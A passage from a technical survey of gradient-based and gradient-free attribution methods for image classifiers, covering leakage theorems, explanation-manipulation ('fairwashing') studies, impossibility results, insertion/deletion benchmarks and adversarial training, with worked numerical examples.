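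By Theorem 1, this dataset has a max-margin classifier whose gradient has the same non-zero length on every block in the first half of the row and is zero on every block in the second half. This is true of every input, wherever its signal lies. With ten blocks and the signal in block 3, the gradients on blocks 1, 2, 4 and 5 are as large as the one on block 3.

The proof constructs the network from only two types of hidden unit. One type has a copy of u* as its weights on each block in the first half, and the other has copies of −u*. Both respond only to the total signal in the first half, so the signal's position does not affect the gradient. The theorem concerns the gradient of the loss, whereas Assumption (A) concerns that of the logit, but in a network with a single output the two gradients are proportional and give the same ranking.

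The theorem proves only that such a classifier exists. The dataset may have other max-margin classifiers with different gradients, and the proof doesn't cover deep networks or real images. So Shah and colleagues also trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on a noise-free version of the dataset with ten blocks of one number each. The network classified every test input correctly, and its gradient was spread evenly over the first five coordinates, which shows that ordinary training finds the solution that leaks in at least this case.

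### Two functions with the same outputs

Two simple functions, which do not come from the paper, show what is going on in that experiment. Each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which is also the label, and the other nine are 0. Let

f1(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

f2(x) = Σ [2 ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) − 2 ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.5)], summed over the first five coordinates

Only ten inputs are possible, and both functions output the correct label on all of them. Suppose x₃ = 1. The gradient of f1 is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which gives x₃ the same score as four coordinates that are zero in the input. The gradient of f2 is (0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is nonzero only for x₃.

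Each gradient is correct for its own function. Raising x₁ from 0 to 0.4 would raise f1 by 0.4 and leave f2 unchanged. But no input in the dataset has a coordinate of 0.4, so accuracy tests could not tell the two functions apart.

Ordinary training favours f1 over f2 because f1 needs less total weight. A network's total weight here is the sum, over its hidden units, of each unit's outgoing weight times the length of the vector of its incoming weights and bias. A network can match f1 on the data with a total weight of about 2.4, while f2 as written needs about 22.4. For the same total weight, f1 therefore has a margin about nine times as large.

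Multiplying the gradient by the input fixes the map of f1, because x₃ is the only coordinate that isn't zero. Setting x₃ to zero would also show that it matters, since the output would fall from 1 to 0. In this example, the error comes from using sensitivity to judge contribution. The BlockMNIST experiments were a harder test of these alternatives, because their null block contains strokes instead of zeros.

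The theorem also cannot by itself explain the negative DiffROAR scores that Shah and colleagues found for ResNets on photographs. A new network can classify every input from the five coordinates with the largest f1 gradients but can only guess from the other five, so DiffROAR is +50 points at k = 50%. At k = 10%, with ties broken at random, it is still +10, compared with +50 for f2. Leakage of this kind makes a gradient map less precise, but the map still beats a random ranking.

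### Adding the same function to every logit

The functions f1 and f2 at least differ on inputs outside the dataset. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that two networks can have different logit gradients even if they assign the same probabilities to every possible input. A classifier turns its logits fᵢ into probabilities with the softmax function:

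pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of every logit shifts by the gradient of g. If g is 1,000 times the brightness of the top-left pixel, that pixel will probably rank first in every map for every image, although adding g doesn't change any prediction.

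Gradients of log-probabilities do not have this problem. They are

∇log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ

and since the probabilities add up to 1, any ∇g in the first term cancels against the second. Suppose a network has only the classes camel and cow and gives camel a probability of 0.9. At a pixel of sky, both logits have a derivative of 5. At a pixel on the hump, the derivative is 2 for camel and −1 for cow. The camel logit's gradient ranks the sky first. The log-probability has a derivative of 0 at the sky and 0.3 at the hump, so it ranks the hump first. It answers the more useful question of what favours camel over cow.

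This may help explain the surprising occlusion maps for BlockMNIST, because both logits could have moved together at the null block. Srinivas and Fleuret make the related recommendation that pixel-deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy rather than in the logit.

Switching to log-probabilities fixes only the shared shift. For the input with x₃ = 1, the log-probability gradient of f1 is about 0.27 on each of the first five coordinates, and that of f2 is about 0.54 on x₃ and zero elsewhere, so f1 still leaks. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that networks with similar losses can also have very different loss gradients. The negative DiffROAR scores remained when Shah and colleagues differentiated the loss, so a shared shift in the logits can't have caused them.

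Logit gradients often look sensible, which is puzzling if they can be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class, on a logarithmic scale and up to a constant. Its gradient would then mark the pixels that, if changed, would make the image more or less typical. In their experiments, training networks to fit the distribution of images better improved the gradient maps, and making the fit worse harmed them. If they are right, a clear outline of a camel in a gradient map may reflect what the network has learned about pictures of camels in general, rather than what separates camels from cows.

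### Training a network to show a false map

Since accuracy does not determine the gradient, a dishonest developer can choose a misleading one. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is scaled to a similar size. The gradient is (0.9, 0.1), which exposes the discrimination. The bank now adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It also adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes, but the gradient for gender, income and taxes is now (0.9, 400.1, −1000). Gender looks irrelevant.

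Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help an auditor who reads each score separately, since the score for income is 400.1 × income and the score for taxes is −400 × income. Adding the scores would reveal the trick, because the total is only 0.1 × income. But the auditor would need to know that the features belong together, which is easy with income and taxes but hard with thousands of pixels.

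Anders and colleagues prove a general version for data whose inputs have n numbers but vary in only m independent directions. Photographs are thought to be like this, because most grids of random pixels look nothing like a photograph. For any classifier and almost any target map, there is another classifier that gives the same output on all the data and whose gradient map nearly matches the target. After rescaling, the mean squared difference between this map and the target is at most m/n. If photographs with 150,528 numbers varied in 1,000 directions, that would be less than 0.007. The second classifier keeps the original gradient in the directions in which the data vary, but its gradient in all other directions can be chosen freely.

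They then did this with real networks, fine-tuning each one to keep its outputs while making its maps look like the number 42. On MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, the similarity (SSIM) between the new maps and the target was around 0.8, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single manipulated network produced false maps for plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already shown that this kind of manipulation works on large ImageNet networks. They fine-tuned VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 with an extra penalty that pushed the maps towards the picture's border, away from the pixels that originally scored highest, or away from the map's original centre. In another version, they tried to swap the maps for an elephant and a fire engine in the same picture. Accuracy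 fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. When they targeted the highest-scoring areas of Grad-CAM maps, the attack succeeded on at least 96% of images for all three networks, although Grad-CAM passes the randomisation tests. The swap worked well on VGG19 but almost never on DenseNet121.

A manipulated network's new map would be correct if the network had started to use different parts of the image. Heo and colleagues tested this on one DenseNet121 by disturbing parts of 10,000 images in the order given by each map. Using the original map's order affected the manipulated and original networks by almost exactly the same amount, while using the new map's order affected both less than a random order did. The manipulated network therefore still relied on the old areas, and its new map was wrong.

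Heo and colleagues mostly attacked Grad-CAM and LRP, so the work of Anders and colleagues is better evidence about plain gradients. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was harder to attack. VGG19's top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses) fell by about 10 points before its SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly false.

The implications of these attacks for gradient maps in general are less clear. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, reject the conclusion that the methods are wrong. They argue that a simple explanation of a complicated model must leave most of it out, and that a gradient correctly describes the one aspect it measures. They add that an attacker may fool individual methods but can't fool every method all the time. They still accept that the attacks show how hard such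 explanations are to interpret, and they recommend using more varied evidence.

That defence is mathematically sound, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether the bank discriminates, not what the partial derivative is. A better reason not to generalise from the attacks is that an honest developer does not train a network to produce a chosen map, such as one showing the number 42. The attacks prove that an accurate network can have a false map, but they don't show that ordinary networks do.

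However, ordinary networks also have the weakness that these manipulations exploit. Training determines the outputs on the data but not the gradient in most directions, so Anders and colleagues expect the gradient in those directions to be more or less random. To remedy this, they estimate the directions in which the data vary near a given image and keep only the part of the gradient that lies in them. This made the maps of the original and manipulated networks look alike. It also made the maps of unmanipulated networks less noisy, as expected if much of the noise lies in the directions that training leaves undetermined. The method needs a lot of computation, taking about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels on a side.

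### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two popular mathematical properties of attribution methods, completeness and linearity, do not help with some common tasks and can make matters worse. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output from the baseline. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, linearity requires each feature's score to depend only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

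The proof is easiest to follow with a single feature, where completeness requires the score to be f(x) − f(x′), with x′ as the baseline. Take x = 1 and x′ = 0, and consider two functions that both equal 0 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1. The first rises to 0.3 at x = 0.8 and is still rising at x = 1, with a gradient of 1. The second rises to 0.7 at x = 0.8 and is falling at x = 1, with a gradient of −1. Both get a score of 0.5, so the score, unlike the gradient, doesn't show whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output.

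Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any number of features. For any behaviour as one feature moves within a set distance of its current value, and any score for that feature, there is a model that has that behaviour and gets that score from every complete and linear method. So no rule for reading the scores can reliably tell two such behaviours apart. If a user applies a rule to decide whether a model is rising or falling, the rule's worst-case success rate on rising models and its worst-case success rate on falling models add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves.

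The theorem assumes that features vary continuously, that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest, and that the model class includes simple piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do. It does not cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs near one input. It also does not cover gradient times input, which isn't complete. For the saturated example in the first table, its scores add up to 0.2, although the output changes by 1.2.

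Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always distinguishes a feature that affects the output from one that does not, provided the change in the feature is small enough. How small the change must be depends on the model, and this is a serious restriction, as the saturated example shows.

A worst-case theorem leaves open whether the methods fail on the networks people actually train, so the researchers tested them on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the direction or size of the change in the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in nearly every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. Changing the 10%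 limit to other values between 1% and 50% gave similar results. The proof that gradients work for small enough changes is therefore of little use for interpreting an image classifier.

The theorem rules out a common reading of Integrated Gradients scores, in which a positive score means that raising the feature would raise the output and a score of zero means that the feature makes no difference. These results don't make the method useless, because the tests all concern sensitivity near the current input, not contribution.

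Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their task, then test it directly by running the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect when testing whether any of 10 pixels matters, if the model's output can't change too steeply. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and argues that this is more worrying than failure on complicated functions. It suggests scoring groups of features instead of single ones. Grouping would also have exposed the bank, because its income and tax scores are misleading only when read separately.

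### Suppressor variables

A map can describe a good model correctly and still give its highest score to a feature that by itself carries no information about the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. The model uses it to cancel noise in another feature, as in the earlier example where the best linear model subtracted x₃ from x₁.

Suppose that a classifier detects a disease from two measurements of a scan. The first, x₁, is the brightness of the suspect tissue, which depends on the disease and on the scanner's settings. The second, x₂, is the brightness of some healthy tissue nearby, which depends on the settings alone. Let z be the effect of the disease and η the effect of the settings, independent of each other and each with a variance of 1:

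x₁ = z + 3η, x₂ = η

The model x₁ − 3x₂ recovers z exactly. Its gradient is (1, −3), so ranking the inputs by gradient magnitude puts the healthy tissue, x₂, well ahead of x₁. If the settings had a larger effect on x₁, the gradient for x₂ would be even larger in magnitude.

None of the remedies for the other problems helps here. The two measurements vary in every direction of the plane, so there is no part of the gradient to discard. The map is faithful in marking x₂, because the model relies on it, and gradient-free methods would mark it too.

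Whether it is also right about the data depends on the definition of a discriminative feature. On its own, x₂ carries no information about the disease, but x₁ and x₂ together predict the label better than x₁ alone. Under Bhalla and colleagues' definition, the healthy tissue is therefore part of the signal, and a map that marks it is correct.

A doctor could still wrongly conclude that the healthy tissue is diseased. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it do not together justify a claim about the phenomenon the model was trained on. In the scan example, the model is perfect and the explanation is accurate, yet the obvious conclusion is false.

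Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2014, in linear models of brain recordings, and Wilming and colleagues later showed that many popular attribution methods give suppressors a non-zero score. For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output instead of by its weight. In the scan example, this gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂, the healthy tissue, a score of 0. But a third measurement that tracked the disease would get a high score even if the model gave it a weight of zero, so the corrected scores show which features vary with the disease rather than which ones the model uses.

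## Comparisons with methods that use no gradients

Gradient-free methods alter the input to remove part of it, then rerun the model to measure how the prediction changes. They work on any model that returns an output, even if its weights are secret. They beat plain gradients in several recent comparisons, but the tests in those comparisons also alter the input and rerun the model, which may favour methods that do the same.

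### How the methods compute their scores

Occlusion covers one patch of the image with a grey or black square, records how far the probability of the predicted class falls, then moves the square and repeats. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, a 16-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 729 positions, so the map takes 730 runs of the model, including one on the intact image.

LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It repeatedly switches off a random selection of them and runs the model on the result. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which superpixels were on, giving more weight to samples close to the original image. Each superpixel's score is its coefficient in the linear model. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, point out that superpixel borders follow edges,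 so the borders can split an outline the network relies on between several patches.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, also fits a linear model to inputs with some features switched off, but it estimates each feature's Shapley value. This is the average change in the output when the feature joins those already present, over every possible order of adding the features. For n features, a sample with s of them switched on gets the weight

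(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from n. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, so the linear model has to match those two outputs exactly. If the fit includes all 2ⁿ combinations, the coefficients equal the Shapley values. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, but 64 features have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so in practice the method samples them. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution* (2025) explains that common Shapley methods fill in the missing features with values from a background dataset.

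RISE covers the image with random masks. Each mask starts as a small grid of on and off cells, which the program enlarges smoothly to the size of the image. The map is an average of N masks, weighted by the model's outputs:

(1 / (N × E[M])) Σ S(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ

Here x ⊙ Mᵢ is the image multiplied by the i-th mask, and E[M] is the average value of a mask. A pixel scores high if the output tends to be high when the pixel is visible. RISE typically uses thousands of masks, according to Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*

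A plain gradient needs one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels there are. Nishankar and colleagues measured an average of 32 milliseconds per map for plain gradients, 0.67 seconds for RISE, 1.5 seconds for LIME and 11 seconds for occlusion. These figures are rough, since SmoothGrad, which averages several gradients, was measured as faster than a single gradient. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) measured 12.8 seconds for RISE, about 1,600 times as long as a plain gradient took. The two RISE times probably differ so much because the user chooses the number of masks.

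### The saturated function again

The function from the first worked example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 0.2x₃, shows how these methods differ. At (1, 1, 1), we remove an input by setting it to zero. The output is then 1 if x₁, x₂ or both are present, plus 0.2 if x₃ is present.

Three inputs have eight possible masks. If RISE uses each mask once, an input's score is the average output over the four masks that show it. For x₁, those outputs are 1, 1.2, 1 and 1.2, so its score is 1.1. For x₃, they are 0.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2, so its score is 0.95.

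| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 4 |
| RISE | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 8 |
| LIME, with equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 8 |

Occlusion removes one input at a time, so it fails in the same way as the gradient. The other three methods remove several inputs at once, so their scores reflect the sharp drop in output when both inputs are missing. LIME's success depends on how it weights its samples, though. If it counted only the samples closest to the original, its scores would approach those of occlusion.

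RISE's scores are useful only for ranking, because an input with no effect would still score 0.85, the average output over all eight masks.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Most comparisons score a ranking of pixels with two curves. For the deletion curve, the experimenter removes the most important pixels first and records the network's output after each step, without retraining it. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion curve starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. Møller and colleagues subtract the deletion area from the insertion area and call the result faithfulness.

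In the example, the gradient's order starts with x₃. Removing x₃ lowers the output to 1.0, removing x₁ leaves it there, and removing x₂ lowers it to 0, for an average of 0.67. RISE's order removes x₁ and x₂ before x₃, which gives outputs of 1.2, 0.2 and 0, for an average of 0.47. On insertion, the output averages 0.87 with the gradient's order and 1.07 with RISE's. The combined score is therefore 0.2 for the gradient and 0.6 for RISE.

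Restoring x₁, then x₃, then x₂ does even better on insertion, averaging 1.13, because x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is there. But it scores 0.73 on deletion, which is worse than RISE. When features are redundant, there may be no single ranking that is best on both curves.

### Recent comparisons

Møller and colleagues tested nine attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks. They blurred the missing pixels for insertion and blacked them out for deletion. The table gives the combined score for four of the methods. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently at each location.

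| Network | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM++ | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.396 | 0.397 | 0.484 | 0.568 |
| VGG16 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.502 | 0.532 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.158 | 0.332 | 0.321 | 0.253 |
| ViT (a transformer) | 0.325 | 0.456 | 0.254 | 0.336 |

RISE clearly beat the plain gradient on the three convolutional networks and barely beat it on the transformer. Integrated Gradients beat RISE on the transformer and on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, so RISE is not the best method for every convolutional network. Møller and colleagues suggest that RISE's smooth masks suit ResNet-50 and VGG16 but not networks that cut the image into patches, as ConvNeXt and ViT do.

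The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues covers 13 methods on ResNet-50 and seven networks from the transformer family, again with 1,000 images. It gives less reason to prefer RISE. One of its measures changes random groups of 224 pixels and correlates the resulting change in output with the pixels' scores. Every method had a correlation close to zero, between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no difference between the methods. This is probably because 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the image. On a related measure, which changes 448 pixels at a time, RISE scored better than plain gradients on four networks and worse on the other four.

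The average rank correlation between methods' results on two networks was 0.35, so a method's success on ResNet-50 is a weak guide to how well it will do on other networks.

Nishankar and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the slower gradient-free methods bring little practical gain. They rely mainly on whether the map's highest point falls inside a box around the object, a measure they show is too easy because a random point succeeds 61% of the time. They also used a stricter measure based on the object's exact outline, but did not compute it for the gradient-free methods.

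The evidence on stability is clearer. Slight changes to the image altered RISE maps less than plain gradient maps on all eight networks. They altered LIME maps more than plain gradient maps on seven of the eight, so avoiding gradients doesn't in itself make a map stable.

In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between RISE and plain gradients on ResNet-101. For correctly classified images, RISE scored 0.622 on insertion and 0.248 on deletion, while the plain gradient scored 0.466 and 0.375.

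### Filtering out the high frequencies

Gradient maps often have high-frequency variation, meaning that their values change sharply from one pixel to the next. Muzellec and colleagues argued in *Saliency strikes back* (2024) that high-frequency noise, caused largely by the pooling steps in convolutional networks, explains much of the poor performance of gradient methods. They claimed that filtering out this noise lets gradient methods compete with slower gradient-free ones.

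When Møller and colleagues retested the filter, the score of plain gradients rose from 0.294 to 0.308 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.374 to 0.407. They present these as results for ResNet-50, but the unfiltered scores match the averages over all four networks.

RISE averaged 0.422. If the filtered scores are also averages, filtering narrowed the gap to RISE by about two thirds for Integrated Gradients but only by a tenth for plain gradients. If the filtered scores are for ResNet-50 alone, filtering lowered the plain gradient's score from 0.396 to 0.308. The retest therefore gives little support to the claim for plain gradients, and its support for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the filtered scores are averages.

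A higher score after filtering would also be ambiguous, because the filter may remove noise that hides the important pixels or may only make the maps smoother. Song and colleagues found that removal tests favour smooth maps.

### Estimating gradients from outputs alone

Some methods use no derivatives but still aim for a gradient-like map. Cai and Wunder add random noise to the input many times and record which changes go with higher outputs. With Gaussian noise ε of variance σ², the estimate is

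(1/n) Σ f(x + εᵢ) × εᵢ / σ²

If brightening a pixel tends to raise the output, the pixel gets a positive score. With enough samples, this estimate converges to the SmoothGrad map for the same noise, so it has the same problem with saturation. At (1, 1, 1) in the example, with noise of standard deviation 0.2, it would again give x₁ and x₂ scores of about zero.

Cai and Wunder therefore replaced the true gradient in the Integrated Gradients formula with the estimate. They say a direct version can at best match Integrated Gradients, so they also changed how the method samples. They report that the resulting method outperforms other gradient-free methods and is competitive with methods that have full access to the network.

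*GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025) developed the idea into a general framework for models that a user can query but not inspect. *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* combines this idea with the remedy that Anders and colleagues proposed for manipulated gradients. It uses an image generator to estimate the part of the gradient along the directions in which real images vary, using only the outputs of the model being explained.

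These methods show that whether a method uses derivatives matters less than how far from the original input it evaluates the model. An estimate made with small amounts of noise misses saturated inputs, just as a gradient does, while Integrated Gradients uses derivatives and still detects them.

### When the test resembles the method

RISE runs the network on partly blacked-out images and gives high scores to pixels whose presence raises the output. The deletion test also runs the network on such images. If a test is close to what a method computes, the method has an advantage on that test that has little to do with explaining the original prediction.

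The resemblance between method and test is even closer in Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, on networks that label every pixel. One method masks each cell of a grid and records how far the average probability in a target region falls. The deletion test blanks the top-ranked 20% of the pixels in that region and records the fall in the same average. The masking method scored best on this test, but a relative of Grad-CAM scored best on insertion, and another relative of Grad-CAM was the fastest and most stable.

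A search can also optimise the score directly, without an attribution method. Gu and colleagues divided each image into 64 regions and ran a greedy search that, at each step, added the region that raised the output most. On ResNet-101 this scored 0.841 on insertion, compared with 0.622 for RISE, but took about 4,100 model runs. Giving the search a better starting set raised insertion to 0.848 but worsened deletion from 0.130 to 0.142, the same kind of conflict as in the three-input example.

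Cai and colleagues, in their paper on retraining tests, cite Wang and Wang's warning that a sequence of removals chosen to change the prediction as much as possible does not necessarily describe how the model reached that prediction. If the highest score made the best explanation, a longer search could replace both RISE and gradients.

### The replacement value

The colour that replaces a missing pixel can determine which method does best on a deletion test, even for a linear model. For example, the gradient of f = 3x₁ + x₂ is (3, 1), which ranks x₁ first. But at the point (0.2, 1), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 0.6, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 1. Occlusion, RISE and gradient times input therefore rank x₂ first, and do better than the gradient on a deletion test that replaces values with zero.

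If the test instead lowers each input by 0.5, changing x₁ lowers the output by 1.5 and changing x₂ lowers it by 0.5, so the plain gradient gives the better ranking. This test measures how sensitive the output is to each input, whereas replacing an input with zero measures how much that input contributes to the output.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for linear models, occlusion, RISE, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all give the best possible deletion score when inputs are replaced with zero. The paper also states that plain gradients are best when random noise between 0 and 1 is added instead, but the proof contains a sign error. Such noise raises each input by 0.5 on average, so adding it first to the inputs with the smallest weights keeps the output lowest. The result does hold if the noise lowers the inputs on average, as in the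 example.

They also tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 with different replacements, including black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement. The insertion ranking was more stable because about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, as measured by the network's internal features. This is worrying because a method may score well on insertion mostly by getting the network back to familiar images fastest. Combining the two curves, as Møller and colleagues do, did not make the rankings stable.

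Møller and colleagues repeated part of their comparison using the same replacement for both the insertion and deletion curves. On ConvNeXt, RISE beat Integrated Gradients with noise (0.266 to 0.138), black (0.267 to 0.191) and blur (0.198 to 0.160). They conclude that the ranking is stable, but in their main comparison, which uses blur for insertion and black for deletion, Integrated Gradients beat RISE on the same network by 0.332 to 0.253.

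### Unfamiliar images

Jain and colleagues (2022) use the term missingness bias for the distortion that arises when a network processes unfamiliar, damaged images. It affects both gradient-free methods and the tests that score them. Suppose a grey square over the sky lowers the camel logit because the square resembles a road. Occlusion would mark the sky as important, and a deletion test with the same grey would confirm this, although the sky contributed nothing.

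A more realistic replacement doesn't always help. Picard and colleagues consider a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an image generator fills in the missing background, it will paint more snow, so the network loses no information. They found that the usual replacements either leave information in the image or make the image unfamiliar, and that networks often made confident predictions even on images made up entirely of a replacement.

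One proposal is to optimise a separate replacement image for each network so that the features reaching its last layer are zero. This improved the trade-off but did not remove it. Transformers can avoid the problem without retraining because they process an image as separate patches, some of which can be left out instead of painted over.

### Fooling gradient-free methods

A dishonest developer can exploit unfamiliar inputs too. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack and colleagues, 2020) shows how to build a classifier that detects whether an input looks like real data or like the artificial samples that LIME and SHAP create, and behaves differently on each. A bank could use gender to score real applicants and only income to score artificial ones. The explanation would then come mostly from the artificial applicants, so gender would look irrelevant.

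Even the simpler trick from the earlier bank example, adding a term in income and taxes that is zero for every real applicant, would work on some Shapley methods. A method that fills in missing features from a background dataset would combine one person's income with another person's taxes. The added term would then be huge, and the scores for income and taxes would be much larger than the score for gender. Gradients and gradient-free methods share this weakness because both depend on how the model responds to inputs that never occur.

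### What a higher score says about gradients

RISE's lead on ResNet-50 is good evidence that it is better than the plain gradient at predicting how that network's output changes as large parts of an image are removed. If "relevant" in Assumption (A) means contribution, this is evidence against ranking pixels by gradient magnitude. But the gradient may still correctly describe the network's response to small changes. The result also gives no direct evidence about which pixels are informative about the label, because the test measures only one trained network's response.

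RISE's lead probably doesn't come only from replacing pixels the same way the test does. RISE blacks out pixels, but on ConvNeXt it still led Integrated Gradients when the test replaced them with noise. On the transformer, the plain gradient came within 0.011 of RISE on a test that suits RISE better, so it is hard to argue that gradients are much worse there.

Gradient-free methods can make the same errors as gradient-based ones. On BlockMNIST, occlusion highlighted the uninformative block, just as plain gradients did. If a network's output actually reacts to uninformative parts of an image, removing that reaction requires changing the network rather than the attribution method.

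## Adversarial training as a fix

A tiny, deliberately chosen change to an image can make a standard network misclassify it, even if a person can't see the change. Adversarial training defends against such changes by applying them to images throughout training, so that the network learns to classify the images correctly. The resulting robust models also have much cleaner gradient maps than standard models, although the method wasn't designed to improve explanations.

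### The training procedure

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss L, which is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

min over θ of E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) ], where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i

The budget ε limits how far the attacker can move each coordinate. Another common version limits the overall length of the change, √(Σδᵢ²).

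Finding the worst change exactly is impractical for a deep network, so most researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each training image, the program:

1. starts with no change, or a random one within the budget;
2. computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, δ ← δ + α × sign(∇L);
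3. cuts back any coordinate that has gone over the budget;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 several times, then updates the weights using the altered image.

Shah and colleagues used eight steps of size ε/4, so each update took nine gradient computations instead of one.

This attack uses the input gradient. Where a score S is roughly linear, an attacker who can move every coordinate by ε can lower S by about ε × Σ|∂S/∂xᵢ|. Every coordinate with a nonzero gradient adds to this drop, so adversarial training favours networks whose gradients are zero at coordinates they don't need to respond to.

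### Attacking the function that leaks

The functions f1 and f2 from the ten-coordinate example of leakage show how adversarial training can help. f1 adds up the five coordinates where the signal can appear, so its gradient is nonzero for all five. f2 ignores any coordinate whose value is between −0.5 and 0.5, so its gradient is nonzero only for the one with the signal.

Suppose x₃ = 1, every other coordinate is 0, and an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.35. Lowering all five coordinates by 0.35 reduces f1 from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which gives the wrong label. The same attack reduces f2 only to 2 × (0.65 − 0.5) = 0.3, because the other four coordinates stay in the range f2 ignores. f2 therefore keeps the correct label, although ordinary training favours f1.

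Shah and colleagues retrained their 10,000-unit network against attacks of this size. It still classified every test input correctly, and its gradient now clearly marked the coordinate with the signal.

Training against a weak attack could leave the leakage in place, because f1 survives any attack below 0.2 and, for the same total weight, has a larger worst-case margin than f2 up to a budget of about 0.19. But if the signal could appear in any of 500 coordinates instead of five, a budget just over 0.002 would defeat the corresponding version of f1. This may be why training with perturbations too small to see can clean up the maps of photographs, which have many thousands of pixels.

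A robust network still has to respond when the signal appears somewhere else. f2 responds strongly to x₁ once x₁ passes 0.5. It has become insensitive only to small changes in x₁ around zero, which are all that a gradient there measures.

Nobody has proved that adversarial training finds a function like f2, even for this dataset. Shah and colleagues conjecture that for budgets close to 0.5, the best robust classifier is proportional to

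Σ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)], summed over the first five coordinates

They prove that its gradient marks only the signal. However, the conjecture can't be right as stated. With a budget of 0.45, the attacker can push this function to 0.65 − 4 × 0.35 = −0.75, while f2 stays at 0.1. The function ignores values only up to one third, a threshold too low for such a strong attack. The general idea still seems right, because the trained networks did develop thresholds. Hidden units that responded mainly to one coordinate had the most influence on the output, and most biases were negative, which makes a ReLU unit ignore small inputs.

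### Results on photographs and BlockMNIST

Adversarially trained models had positive DiffROAR scores on all four of Shah and colleagues' datasets, so a new network learned more from the top-ranked pixels than from the bottom-ranked ones. Allowing larger perturbations during training gave higher scores. When a fifth of each image was kept, DenseNet-121, Inception v3 and VGG-11 scored no more than about 2 points after standard training but roughly 15 after adversarial training with perturbations of up to 6/255 per coordinate.

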